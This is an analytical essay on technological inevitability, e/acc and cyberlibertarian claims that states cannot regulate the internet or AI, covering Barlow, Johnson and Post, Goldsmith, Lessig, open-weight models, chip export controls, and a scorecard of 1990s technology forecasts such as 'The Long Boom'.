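In *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, on his blog The Technium, Kelly separates two senses of "inevitable". A technology is inevitable in the weak sense if somebody will build it at least once, and in the strong sense if it will come into common use with a momentum that people's choices can't divert. An artist sketched a picture phone in 1878, the German post office demonstrated working ones in 1938, and AT&T sold a service after the New York World's Fair of 1964, but it peaked at about 500 subscribers. Kelly admitted 45 years after the fair that video calls were still uncommon. They became routine during the Covid-19 pandemic, which helps his case, but in the 1970s nobody could have told whether the picture phone was delayed or had failed for good.

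Gene editing in human embryos has so far been inevitable only in the weak sense. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A court sent him to prison the next year, and fertility clinics did not take up the practice.

Kelly also looked for large-scale bans on technology over the last thousand years and found about 40. He writes in *The Futility of Prohibition* that Japan outlawed guns for a century and Ming China banned ocean-going exploration ships for three centuries, but that few other bans lasted as long and recent ones ended sooner. He concluded that bans are "in effect postponements". His chart of how long the bans lasted can't support the claim that they have become shorter, because it includes only bans that have ended. A ban that began 20 years before he drew the chart could appear on it only if it had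 lasted less than 20 years, so recent bans were certain to look short.

Some bans have held so far. The Canadian website CIS (2025) lists Germany, France and Canada among the many countries that forbid reproductive human cloning, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone in the three decades since Dolly the sheep. CIS also cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which every country ratified and which banned most of the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The University of Michigan School of Information credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting nuclear weapons, an 80-year-old technology, to eight or nine countries.

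Nuclear power is a harder case for Kelly, because it was useful, profitable in places and already working, yet three rich countries with access to the same physics made different choices about it. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by the research group AI Impacts, observes that someone in 1978 would have been surprised to learn that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. Plants already under construction did open in the meantime. France came to draw most of its electricity from reactors, while Germany built a large industry and then closed it.

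Supersonic airliners failed for commercial as well as legal reasons. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, which left Concorde with ocean routes, high fuel bills and few buyers. The airlines retired it in 2003. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban, and companies are trying again to build supersonic airliners. Kelly could therefore call the failure another postponement, and because his forecast has no date, no delay can refute it.

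Other bans have failed. After American courts shut down the music-sharing service Napster in 2001, its users moved to successors with no central server to switch off. Copying a song costs nothing and is easy to hide, whereas enriching uranium takes a large plant that inspectors can find. Bans on CFCs and cloning were also easier to sustain, because manufacturers could replace CFCs and few people want a clone. These practical differences explain what happened better than a general law about technology does. AI shares features with both the technologies that were successfully restricted and those that weren't. Training a leading model takes a conspicuous data centre, but once a company publishes the finished model, anyone with a copy can pass it on.

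### Winner's explanation

The American political theorist Langdon Winner explained in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) how technology could seem to run itself without having any will or direction of its own. People adopt a machine for a limited purpose and then reorganise their lives around it. Eventually they adjust their aims to suit what the machine can do, which Winner called "reverse adaptation". Kelly repeats Winner's example of the Sámi reindeer herders around Sevettijärvi, in northern Finland, who chose to replace their skis and dogsleds with snowmobiles but did not intend the effects on the ecology and social ties on which their culture depended.

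Winner was developing an idea of the French philosopher Jacques Ellul. Reason's *Accelerating Change* quotes Ellul's claim that efficiency had become "a necessity imposed on all human activity". Ellul thought this was a disaster. To support his own view, Kelly quotes Winner's remark that technology moves onward "as if by cause and effect". The words "as if" are important, because Winner attributed the momentum to dependence that people had built up without much thought. He suggested doing without some technologies for a time to find out what people had come to depend on.

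If Winner is right, people should argue about a technology before they depend on it, because that is when they have the most control over it. Verdon and bayeslord instead recommend letting the market find uses for a new technology first. Winner's account also fits nuclear power better than Kelly's does. A pull from the technology itself should have moved France, Germany and the United States in the same direction, but they took different paths.

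### From "is" to "ought"

Technology's direction might be bad even if nobody could change it. In 1740 David Hume complained that moralists move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. The chip designer Carver Mead, Gilder's chief inspiration, offered the motto "Listen to the technology and find out what it is telling you", which Chronicles quotes from *Microcosm*. This is good advice for an engineer laying out a circuit, but a legislator needs another reason to think that what is easy to build is also worth having.

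Kelly grants that technology creates about as many problems as it solves, but he thinks the extra choices it brings make it beneficial overall. As evidence, he points to people who leave beautiful Greek islands for crowded cities. Their decisions show what they value, but a new option for one person can remove options from others. A recipe for a deadly pathogen, for example, might give one laboratory an extra choice and leave everybody else with none.

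Kelly also describes technology's direction in terms that already imply it is good. He lists a dozen qualities that he says technology tends to increase, including complexity, efficiency, opportunity and beauty. If the direction is defined partly by opportunity and beauty, it is good by definition, but it is then much harder to show that technology is heading that way.

### The "will of the universe"

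Years before e/acc, Kelly had declared that "Technology is a cosmic force" in *Cosmic Origins of Extropy*, whose title borrows the Extropians' word. In another post on The Technium, he had traced evolution, intelligence and the acceleration of technology to the energy differences left by the big bang. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and bayeslord give much the same account but add a theorem.

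The theorem, in the form the physicist Gavin Crooks gave it, compares the probability of a microscopic process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forwards) ÷ P(backwards) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the total entropy the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. If ΔS is ten times k, the forward process is about 22,000 times more likely than its reversal. Jeremy England reasoned that matter driven by an outside energy source may settle into arrangements that absorbed and released a lot of energy as they formed, because those changes are hard to reverse. He called this dissipative adaptation.

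Verdon and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into more entropy. But the exponential in the formula compares how likely a change is with how likely its reversal is, while they use it to compare different futures. To compare two outcomes, England also has to account for how stable each one is and how easily the matter can reach it, and either factor can outweigh the energy released. Nobody has derived a result about companies or governments from this. A society that releases a powerful AI system immediately and one that tests it for three years first both produce plenty of entropy, and the theorem doesn't show which is favored. On the questions e/acc supporters care about, the physics restates Kelly's story in more exact language but adds no argument for it.

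Their claim that capitalism is a form of intelligence has a precedent in Rothschild, who described the firm as an "intelligent, creative organization". They extend the idea to the whole economy. This is partly right, because prices help strangers solve problems that none of them fully understands. But people recognise intelligence by how well it serves some goal, and competition mostly serves the goals of those who can pay. Chemical companies sold CFCs because they were cheap, stable and safe to handle, and no price included the damage to the ozone layer. Competition later led the same industry to produce substitutes, but only because governments had agreed by treaty to ban CFCs.

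The parallel with Kelly and Rothschild is therefore close. Andreessen plausibly drew on these writers, since he lists Kelly and Gilder among his patron saints, but nobody has shown that the *Notes* did, and they do not credit Kelly, Gilder or Rothschild. Gilder and Rothschild also put their ideas to a similar use. Gilder's chapter argued against people who wanted an industrial policy for American chip-making, and Rothschild's book argued against economic planners. Kelly instead wanted people to foresee what was coming and prepare for it, and he compared the technium to a child whom parents must teach good values before letting go.

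### Campaigning for the inevitable

It is odd that e/acc campaigns for acceleration if the universe already favours it. In Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, Mike Brock, a former technology executive, accused e/acc of technological determinism, much as Barbrook and Cameron had accused the *Wired* circle in 1995. The charge fits the *Notes* better than it fits Andreessen, because he wants people to propel technology deliberately, which would be unnecessary if its destination were inevitable.

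Brock also compared e/acc to the Marxist belief in inevitable revolution. Marx answered the puzzle in the preface to *Capital*, where he wrote that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". Accelerationists can likewise hold that the destination is fixed while the speed and manner of arrival are open. Kelly similarly called the evolution of new technologies inevitable but wrote that "the character of each technology is up to us." He thought that electrification had to come, for instance, but that people could choose the voltage, the patent rules and whether to run the business for profit.

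This answer removes the contradiction, but it also applies to regulators. If campaigners can bring a technology forward by ten years, regulators can delay it by ten years and use the time to change its form. Inevitability is then no longer a reason to hurry, and accelerationists have to show that the faster path is better.

Verdon warns that societies must "accelerate or die". China's experience supports him, since it stopped building ocean-going ships while Europeans kept building them and came to dominate the sea routes. But the countries that gave up CFCs avoided falling behind their rivals by giving them up together.

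## Cyberlibertarianism and the claim that technology escapes regulation

Governments could give up CFCs together because each could enforce the ban on its own manufacturers. By contrast, many people who wrote about the internet in the 1990s believed that governments could not enforce laws there and should not try. Critics call this outlook cyberlibertarianism, and *Cybernetic Utopias* (2025) traces today's libertarian thinking about AI back to it. When accelerationists say that nobody can stop AI, they revive an argument that lawyers had already debated in detail about the internet.

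### Winner's definition

The term "cyberlibertarianism" comes from Langdon Winner, who had explained in the 1970s how people come to depend on their machines. In *Cyberlibertarian Myths and the Prospects for Community* (1997), he used it for ideas that combined "ecstatic enthusiasm for electronically mediated forms of living" with right-wing libertarian views of freedom, economics and politics. Duggan's angry blog post, *The Intolerable Hypocrisy of Cyberlibertarianism*, groups Winner's material into four claims: technology is unstoppable and people must adapt to it, its purpose is to free the individual, free markets should direct it, and the result will be harmonious communities. Winner illustrated the first claim by quoting Stewart Brand, later one of Andreessen's patron saints: "Technology is rapidly accelerating and you have to keep up." Verdon's "accelerate or die" gives the same advice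 more harshly.

A libertarian can want free individuals and free markets without thinking that computers will bring about either. Suppose a government orders a website to close. A libertarian objects that the government has no right to do so, and a civil-liberties lawyer asks a court to overturn the order. A cyberlibertarian expects the order to fail because readers will find the site somewhere else. The lawyer depends on a working state, since a ruling has no effect if officials ignore it. The critic David Golumbia later used the word "cyberlibertarian" broadly. A hostile review, *David Golumbia's Cyberlibertarianism*, complained that his usage covered the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) as well as Facebook.

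The early internet made the cyberlibertarian's expectation look reasonable because it worked even though nobody seemed to be in charge. The legal scholar James Boyle wrote in *Foucault in Cyberspace* (2000) that anyone trying to invent a technology that "makes libertarianism attractive" would come up with the internet.

### The "Magna Carta" of 1994

Winner's main target was a manifesto that the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a Washington think tank, published in August 1994. *Cyberspace and the American Dream: A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age* (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994) described a "Third Wave" of history in which knowledge would replace land and factories as the main source of wealth. Esther Dyson published a newsletter on the computer industry. Her co-authors included Alvin Toffler, who had popularised the idea of the three waves, and George Keyworth, once Ronald Reagan's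 science adviser. Winner called the foundation a creation of Newt Gingrich and his associates, in a passage that Fernhout (2010) reproduced in *Langdon Winner's homepage essay on cyberlibertarianism*. Gingrich became Speaker of the House of Representatives five months after the manifesto appeared.

Much of "Cyberspace and the American Dream" resembles e/acc writing. It is sure that "the Third Wave will arrive", but still gives political leaders a duty to "hasten" it. It describes the new society's complexity as "too great for any centrally planned bureaucracy to manage" and predicts that the government will shrink by perhaps half. It favors what it calls dynamic competition, in which new technologies displace old ones, as the car displaced the horse, over ordinary competition, which might breed faster horses.

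"Cyberspace and the American Dream: A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age" (1994) assumes the state still has power. It quotes Ayn Rand on the government's duty to define property rights, and calls this "perhaps the single most urgent and important task" of information policy. It also says the transition to the knowledge age would need "a level of government activity not seen since the New Deal". It criticizes officials for applying the wrong rules, but does not dispute the state's ability to regulate.

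Dyson and colleagues wrote that "Government does not own cyberspace, the people do", but by this they meant private ownership, and the owners they discussed at greatest length were cable and telephone companies. They wanted regulators to let these companies combine their networks, and they called it "socially elitist" to force the companies to compete. Winner objected that this way of thinking tended to "conflate the activities of freedom seeking individuals" with those of huge firms.

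"Cyberspace and the American Dream" had a practical case for letting phone and cable companies collaborate, since two companies that each lay a cable to every house will spend more than one company would. It also called for antitrust law to replace price regulation. But a firm that controls both the phone line and the television cable into a house is an obvious candidate for antitrust action, so the manifesto called for competition in general and an exception for the companies best placed to avoid it. Winner's criticism applies to AI too. A programmer's freedom to share code differs from a large laboratory's freedom to train whatever it likes, and a reason for protecting one may not be a reason for protecting the other.

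### Barlow's Declaration

On 8 February 1996 President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act. The Act gave the deregulators much of what they wanted, including letting telephone and cable companies enter each other's markets. It also contained the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to send "indecent" material to children over the internet or to display "patently offensive" material where they could see it.

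John Perry Barlow was in Davos for the World Economic Forum. He had been a cattle rancher in Wyoming and a lyricist for the Grateful Dead, and had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation to defend freedom online. The publishers of a photographic book on cyberspace had asked him to contribute, and he decided to "dump some tea in the virtual harbor" instead. His covering email said the Act imposed fines of up to $250,000 for saying "shit" online. The crime actually depended on whether children could see the word, which they usually could on a public discussion list.

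In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told governments, which he called "weary giants of flesh and steel", that they had "no moral right to rule us" and no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". These claims need separate defences, though people often quote them as one idea. A government may have the right to ban fraud but be unable to catch the fraudsters, and it may be able to silence a newspaper that it has no right to silence.

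Barlow borrowed his claim about rights from Thomas Jefferson. He argued that governments need the consent of the governed, and that the people of cyberspace had not given theirs. He said they had built the place themselves, had their own unwritten rules, and would deal with any real wrongs by their own means. His history was partly wrong. He called cyberspace "an act of nature" that no government could build like a public works project, but the American government had paid for the network from which the internet grew and had funded a main part of the internet until the year before he wrote this.

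Consent is also a harder standard to meet than John Perry Barlow acknowledged. He admitted that cyberspace had no elected government and that he spoke with no authority except that of liberty. Few users had agreed to the unwritten rules he invoked, and people who never went online had agreed to none of them, though a libel posted there could ruin them.

His promise of self-government did come true, but in a way he would not have liked. Online communities had to deal with abuse, and the large ones hired thousands of moderators, with rule books and appeals. Sobel and Grimmelmann argue in *No Mods, No Masters* that this bureaucracy mostly grew out of the communities themselves, and that the dream of a digital world free from all human control is "a mirage". Even if users had escaped the government's jurisdiction, they would still have had to follow a company's rules.

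Barlow soon had second thoughts about his tone. The reprint *John Perry Barlow's Declaration of Independence for Cyberspace* (1996) quotes a follow-up for *Wired* in which he said he might have put some things "more temperately" but was not sorry. By 2004 he was saying that "we all get older and smarter", according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (2015).

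### Why states would be unable to govern the internet

Barlow asserted that states were unable to rule more than he argued it. His reasons, together with those of the legal scholars who agreed with him, amount to the following argument:

1. A state enforces its laws by controlling a territory and the people and things in it.
2. Online activity has no territory. A message costs the same to send next door or to Brazil, and an internet address need not reveal where a machine is.
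3. Online identities have no bodies, so there is nobody to arrest.
4. Users can route around any barrier that a state puts up.
5. States therefore cannot enforce their laws online.

John Gilmore, another founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, compressed the fourth step into a slogan: "The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it." (Encryption, which hides what a message contains, gave the argument extra force.)

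Johnson and Post (1996) made the scholarly version of this claim in *Law And Borders*, published in the *Stanford Law Review*. They gave the example of Minnesota, whose attorney general claimed authority over a foreign gambling website because people in Minnesota could open it. By that reasoning, they argued, Singapore or Iraq could regulate any American company whose website people there could open. Every page on the web would then have to obey every law in the world. Users would also have no warning of which law applied, because nothing marks the border between one country's part of the network and another's.

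They were more cautious than Barlow. They called efforts to control information at the border futile "at least in countries that hope to participate in global commerce", so a country willing to cut itself off might still control it. They asked governments to treat cyberspace as a separate place, rather than to go away, and to defer to its rules as long as those rules did not harm the vital interests of people outside. Governments already let churches and stock exchanges run their own affairs in much the same way.

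Johnson and Post were impressed by how easily people could set up borders inside cyberspace with passwords, fees and a few lines of code, but this observation weakens the second step of their argument. If programmers can set up a border around a chat room, they can set one up around a country such as France. The network of 1996 ignored geography because its designers didn't need to consider it, but later designers might need to.

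### People, equipment and a French court

In *Against Cyberanarchy*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith rejected the idea of cyberspace as a place. He pointed out that online dealings involve people in one country dealing with people in another, as telephone calls and letters do. Those people have bodies, and usually bank accounts, that governments can reach. Barlow had conceded the point about bodies near the end of his Declaration, where he declared his virtual self immune "even as we continue to consent to your rule over our bodies". A government can therefore enforce its laws on people's online conduct by threatening to imprison them.

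Goldsmith also thought Johnson and Post had exaggerated the danger of every law applying everywhere. The island of Tobago could pass a law binding the whole world, he wrote, but could enforce it only against people it could reach. Most users have no property in most countries and will never visit them, so in practice they have to worry about very few legal systems. Large companies have to worry about more, as they always have.

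Goldsmith argued that even when someone deliberately publishes from abroad to avoid the law, a state can act on the local end of the transaction. It can punish residents who download the material, make local internet providers block it, or regulate the equipment that receives it. Gilmore's slogan is true of the determined engineers who will still get through, but, as Goldsmith put it, "regulation need not be perfect to be effective". A rule works if it makes the activity expensive or troublesome enough that few people bother.

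A French court tested this claim in 2000, in a case recounted by the Hoover Institution. Yahoo's California-based auction site listed Nazi memorabilia, which French law forbids people to trade. Yahoo said it could not tell which of its visitors were French. The court appointed three experts, who estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70 per cent of them from their internet addresses, and about 90 per cent if it also asked them their nationality. The judge ordered Yahoo to keep the items from French users.

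Goldsmith thought the ruling was a sensible compromise because it required only Yahoo's best efforts, and France could enforce it because Yahoo did business there. A small site with no French presence could ignore such a ruling. But the case also gave Johnson and Post some support, because it showed that a state regulating the network could also restrict people in other countries. Early in 2001 Yahoo barred such items from its auctions everywhere, so Americans lost access to goods that were legal in America. Something similar had happened in 1995, when prosecutors in Bavaria threatened the online service CompuServe over pornography. CompuServe had no way to block the material in Germany alone, so it blocked it for customers worldwide.

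Goldsmith and Wu (2006), in *Who Controls the Internet?*, placed the French case in a longer history of governments reasserting their authority. They described how eBay struggled with fraud until it learned to trust the FBI. Movius (2007) identifies their main argument as the claim that governments keep control through "local intermediaries", the companies that stand between users and what they want. These included internet providers, search engines and payment companies, which had offices that officials could find. Johnson and Post had focused instead on the sender and the receiver, whom they thought no official could find. As the internet grew, people came to rely on a few of these intermediaries, which made regulation easier.

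### Code and its owners

Lawrence Lessig, then at Harvard Law School, agreed that the internet of the 1990s was hard to regulate but denied that it had to be. Under its basic protocols, machines pass data along without checking who sent it or what it contains. This made it hard for governments to enforce laws online, but engineers could add both checks. Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, reported that companies were already doing so for their own reasons. Online shops, for example, need to know who is paying. He thought no idea was more dangerous to liberty online than the belief that the internet's code would guarantee that liberty.

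Software also regulates people directly. A speed limit works through the threat of a fine, but a program can block the copying of a song without any police. Lessig used proof of identity as an example of a choice hidden in code. An adults-only site could accept a certificate that shows only that a visitor is over 18, or one that also reveals a name and address. Either would be enough for the site, but programmers have no particular reason to build the first, which protects privacy, unless customers or the law require it.

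When a government withdraws, the people who write the code still decide what users can do. "Our choice is not between 'regulation' and 'no regulation,'" Lessig wrote. He still wanted the market, not the state, to move first, and he wanted citizens to test its products, like the laws of Congress, against constitutional values. E/acc supporters would reply that competition disciplines companies better than citizens could. That is sometimes true, but customers can't leave a company over something they don't know about. In 1999 RealJukebox, a popular music program, was secretly reporting on its users' hard disks, and the company stopped after outsiders exposed it.

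### A freedom that the law made

The ACLU defeated the Communications Decency Act's bans on indecent and patently offensive speech through a lawsuit, rather than by finding a technical way around them. In June 1997, in *Reno v. ACLU*, the Supreme Court struck down the bans because they would have suppressed a great deal of speech that adults had a constitutional right to. Barlow had told governments 16 months earlier that they had no sovereignty where he gathered, but a branch of the American government secured most of what he wanted.

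The Court relied partly on the fact that websites then had no cheap way to check a visitor's age. In a separate opinion, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor expected that to change and thought Congress might one day be able to divide cyberspace into zones for adults and children. In June 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic sites verify their visitors' ages. Better identification technology had expanded what a legislature may do, which made Lessig's point about code part of constitutional law.

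Another part of the 1996 Act, known as Section 230, survived and became more important than the part that was struck down. Under it, a website is not treated as the publisher of what its users post, so someone who is libeled can generally sue the user who wrote the post but not the site. In 1995 a New York judge had held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its boards. The ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate at all, and two congressmen wrote Section 230 to reverse it. Without Section 230, a company could hardly have risked carrying millions of posts a day.

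Congress can also take such protection away. In 2018 it did so for sites that promote prostitution. Within days of the Senate's vote, the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its personal ads, although the network's design hadn't changed. Companies that run chatbots may never receive the same protection, because the words a chatbot produces are arguably the company's own and not a user's.

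### The same argument about AI

The claim that nobody can regulate AI usually rests on two premises. The first is that a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. The second is that if one country restricts AI, developers in another will build it anyway.

The first argument resembles Barlow's claim that anything the mind creates can be "reproduced and distributed infinitely at no cost". The second accepts that a state can control its own companies but warns that it will fall behind other countries if it does. A country that fears losing a race may choose not to regulate, but this is a problem of incentives, which states sometimes solve by agreement, as they did with CFCs. Johnson and Post had also blurred the difference between being unable to regulate and choosing not to when they limited their claim to countries that wanted a share of global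 trade.

Verdon and bayeslord make a third argument, that planners understand society too poorly to steer it. This argument doesn't depend on whether regulation can be enforced, since officials may be able to shut a data centre without knowing what will follow. On this point the founders are closer to the "Magna Carta" than to Barlow, and Gilder is again a possible but unproven link. Investors have also used e/acc to argue for lifting regulation from an industry, as the "Magna Carta" did, whereas Barlow was protesting against censorship.

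How well the old argument fits AI depends on which activity a government wants to control.

| | Training a leading model | A company's chatbot | A published model on a private computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a state find it? | Yes, it fills a large data centre | Yes, through the company | Rarely |
| Whom can the state penalise? | The developer and its suppliers | The company | The user, or a site offering the file |
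| How can people evade the rule? | Train abroad or smuggle chips | Use a foreign service | Copy the file |

Training needs far more territory and equipment than anything Barlow had in mind. Only the last column resembles his cyberspace.

### Open weights

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that approached the best American ones at reasoning, and published its weights for anyone to use. At the end of the month Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, much as Goldsmith would have predicted. But the weights stayed online, where Italians could still download them.

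The next month Perplexity, an American company, published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. China's rules had shaped R1's answers even for users abroad, and Perplexity's retraining removed that influence. Retraining can also remove a model's safety training. The software Lessig described could govern its users because they couldn't easily change it, but users can change a model whose weights are open.

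Barlow's argument is strongest here, though the size of the model limits it. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, so a user needs at least nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold them. Most people who want the full model will therefore rent it from a company, which regulators can reach. Smaller versions run on a laptop, beyond anyone's reach, but they are less capable. The models a laptop can run will get better every year, though, which makes regulation harder.

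In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were making sexualised pictures of real people. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. The social network X, where much of this was happening, then said it would stop users from generating such pictures in countries where they are illegal, which is what the French court had asked of Yahoo 25 years before. These measures apply to a hosted service and do not affect someone who makes the same pictures with an open model at home.

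A state can best control an open model before its developer publishes it, while there is only one company to deal with and there are no copies to track down. Even then, the state can act only on developers within its reach. American officials accepted a version of this limit in January 2025, when they wrote export controls on the weights of the most powerful models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

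### Chips

Chips are a much better target for regulation because they are physical objects, few companies can design the best ones, and one company in Taiwan, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of those. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule even covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology. American officials can therefore decide what a Taiwanese factory may ship to a Chinese customer, although Johnson and Post thought that a state's power would fade beyond its borders.

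Nvidia, the main designer, responded by making weaker chips that fell just within the limits. The government then lowered the limits, and in April 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, Nvidia's latest chip for China. It relented in July. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department set out the conditions. Officials changed their minds about what to permit, but each decision altered what Nvidia could legally sell.

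Hardware can also evade regulation, through smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, a range that reflects how little is known about the trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's chips. This smuggling is a serious breach of export controls, but it is slower and more expensive than copying a file, and smuggled chips still need a building, electricity and repairs.

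DeepSeek is evidence for both sides. It trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 of the weakened chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, so the controls did not keep a Chinese company from coming close to the leaders. But its founder had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls made his work harder but not impossible, and Goldsmith claimed no more than that for regulation. The controls also work only as long as China cannot make equivalent chips itself. If its factories catch up, American officials will lose this means of control, and the two governments will be able to limit the most powerful systems only by agreement.

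## How the predictions of the 1990s turned out

Many of the forecasts that technology enthusiasts made in the 1990s about the internet, the economy and AI can now be checked. The results give some evidence of how well people who think like accelerationists can predict the future.

### Choosing the forecasts

Selective quotation can make any futurist look brilliant or foolish. A fair test needs forecasts that were recorded before the event and chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, chose which science fiction writers to grade by searching for the "Big Three" and taking the names that came up. A larger study by Mullins was designed to check at least 400 forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Elon University has a database of predictions about the early internet from 1990 to 1995.

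Claims about technology also need to be graded separately from claims about politics and society, even when one sentence contains both, because a single grade of "half right" wouldn't show which half was wrong. In 2004 the university's researchers, partly inspired by the database, wrote some deliberately provocative statements for experts to discuss. One was that by 2014 the internet would greatly enlarge people's social networks and so "enhance trust in society". The networks did grow, and Facebook alone had more than a billion users by 2014. But Americans were no more likely than before to tell pollsters that most people can be trusted.

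### Six predictions about the internet

Six predictions were common among internet enthusiasts by 1997, and each concerns something that somebody now measures.

The prediction that almost everyone would get online came closest to being true. In 1995 less than 1 per cent of people used the internet. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 6 billion people, about three-quarters of the world's population, were using it in 2025. The share was 94 per cent in rich countries but only 23 per cent in the poorest. Enthusiasts also foresaw some of the devices. In 1995 Bill Gates described a pocket-sized gadget that would store photographs, receive messages and display maps, as Tolomia recalls in *25 technology predictions from 30 years ago and how accurate they were*.

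The prediction that censorship would fail was much less accurate. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors civil liberties, reported in 2025 that internet freedom had declined around the world for the fifteenth year in a row. Conditions had worsened in 28 of the 72 countries it studied and improved in 17. China and Myanmar scored lowest, with 9 out of 100 each. Access Now, which campaigns for digital rights, counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. The net can't route around censorship, as John Gilmore had said it does, when a government has switched off the network. Freedom House's series does not go back to 1995, though, when hardly anyone in China was online. Even with censorship, a Chinese reader can probably find far more online today than then.

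Many people also expected middlemen to disappear once buyers could deal directly with sellers. Travel agents and record shops did lose much of their business, but new middlemen replaced them. Amazon handles roughly two-fifths of online retail sales in the United States, and Apple has charged many app developers a commission of up to 30 per cent.

George Gilder's forecast that power would move down to the individual was right about publishing, since anyone with a phone can now reach a worldwide audience, but not about search, which Google dominates. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. Google handled about 90 per cent of American searches, and in 2021 it had paid Apple and other companies more than $26 billion to be the default search engine. In September 2025 Mehta banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google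 to share some of its data with competitors. He didn't make it sell its browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search.

Another prediction, made in Timothy May's manifesto for crypto-anarchy, was that states would lose the power to tax. In the rich countries of the OECD, tax revenue averaged about 33 per cent of national income in 2000 and about 34 per cent in 2024. Large companies did learn to shift profits to tax havens, but they relied on accountants and foreign subsidiaries far more than on encryption. In 2018 the US Supreme Court allowed American states to collect sales tax from online sellers with no premises in the state.

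Finally, Gilder expected microelectronics to undermine every totalitarian regime. According to V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, 72 per cent of the world's population lived under autocracies in 2024, the highest share since 1978. That figure depends heavily on V-Dem's judgement that India, with about 18 per cent of the world's people, is an autocracy, but the share would still be more than half if India were counted as a democracy. Protesters in Tunisia and Egypt used social media against their rulers in 2011, but governments have since learned to use the same networks for surveillance.

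These results show that the enthusiasts were wrong to infer a political outcome from a network's design, but not that the internet strengthened dictators, who might have done just as well without it.

### "The Long Boom"

In July 1997 *Wired* published "The Long Boom" by Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden, who wrote it as a future historian's account of the years 1980 to 2020. In their account, five waves of technology (computers, telecommunications, biotechnology, nanotechnology and alternative energy) and the spread of open markets would bring 25 years of prosperity without ruining the environment.

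Schwartz and Leyden called this a scenario, not a prediction. In *The Curse of the Long Boom*, Karpf argues that a scenario of this kind is just a prediction with "built-in plausible deniability". He has a point, since Schwartz and Leyden also described many of the trends as almost certain, wrote that the rise of Asia "simply can't be stopped", and attached dates to dozens of events.

| Forecast in "The Long Boom" | What happened |
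|---|---|
| Online sales reach $10 billion by 2000 | They passed $25 billion in the United States alone |
| The Teledesic satellite network brings the internet to the whole planet by 2002 | The company stopped work that year |
| China absorbs Taiwan by about 2005 | It did not |
| Oil prices collapse by 2008 as carmakers turn to hydrogen | Oil reached a record $147 a barrel that July, then crashed with the world economy |
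| Intel builds a chip with a billion transistors around 2010 | Intel did so in 2005, according to New Statesman |
| Computers translate speech reliably, in real time, by 2015 | They came close about a decade late |
| Almost all new cars are hybrids by 2020, mostly running on hydrogen | Most new cars still ran on petrol or diesel |
| People land on Mars in 2020, watched by 11 billion others | Nobody went, and the world had 7.8 billion people |

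Schwartz and Leyden's predictions about chips and online shopping were good and, if anything, too cautious. Their predictions about cars, space and politics were poor. The optimists of the 1990s understood computing but expected everything else to improve at the same speed, so they misjudged other technologies as well as society.

Their main economic forecast was that world growth, which they put at just over 4 per cent in 1996, would reach 6 per cent by 2005. An economy that grows by 6 per cent a year more than quadruples in 25 years. From 1997 to 2019 the world economy grew by between 3 and 4 per cent a year, depending on how economists convert currencies. At that rate it is between two and two and a half times as large after 25 years. Growth came closest to 6 per cent in 2006 and 2007, just before the financial crisis. Shares did boom, but New Statesman notes that productivity growth fell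 and real wages stagnated in technology-rich Britain during the ten-year rise in the stock market that began in 2009.

Schwartz and Leyden also published ten "scenario spoilers", events that might cut the boom short. They included a new cold war between China and America, a Russian kleptocracy and an uncontrollable plague. In *Revisiting the Long Boom*, Jason Kottke judged that seven of the ten had happened, and people share similar lists online as proof that the optimists had cursed themselves.

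Kottke was generous to the pessimists, however, since vague forecasts of trouble are as easy to confirm as vague forecasts of progress. The plague on the list killed "upward of 200 million people", and Covid-19 killed perhaps a tenth as many. Another spoiler was that European integration would stop. Britain left the European Union, but the Union still grew from 15 members in 1997 to 27.

In a 2022 essay that Karpf quotes at length, Leyden agreed that all ten of the article's spoilers had appeared "in some form" but said they had not stopped the main story. He cited the growth of the internet from 25 million to 4 billion users and the 800 million people China had lifted out of extreme poverty. Karpf replied that anyone who adjusts old predictions until they seem to have been right all along will never learn from them. He was especially annoyed that Leyden had gone on to forecast a "Long Boom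 Squared" for 2025 to 2050, with ten new spoilers.

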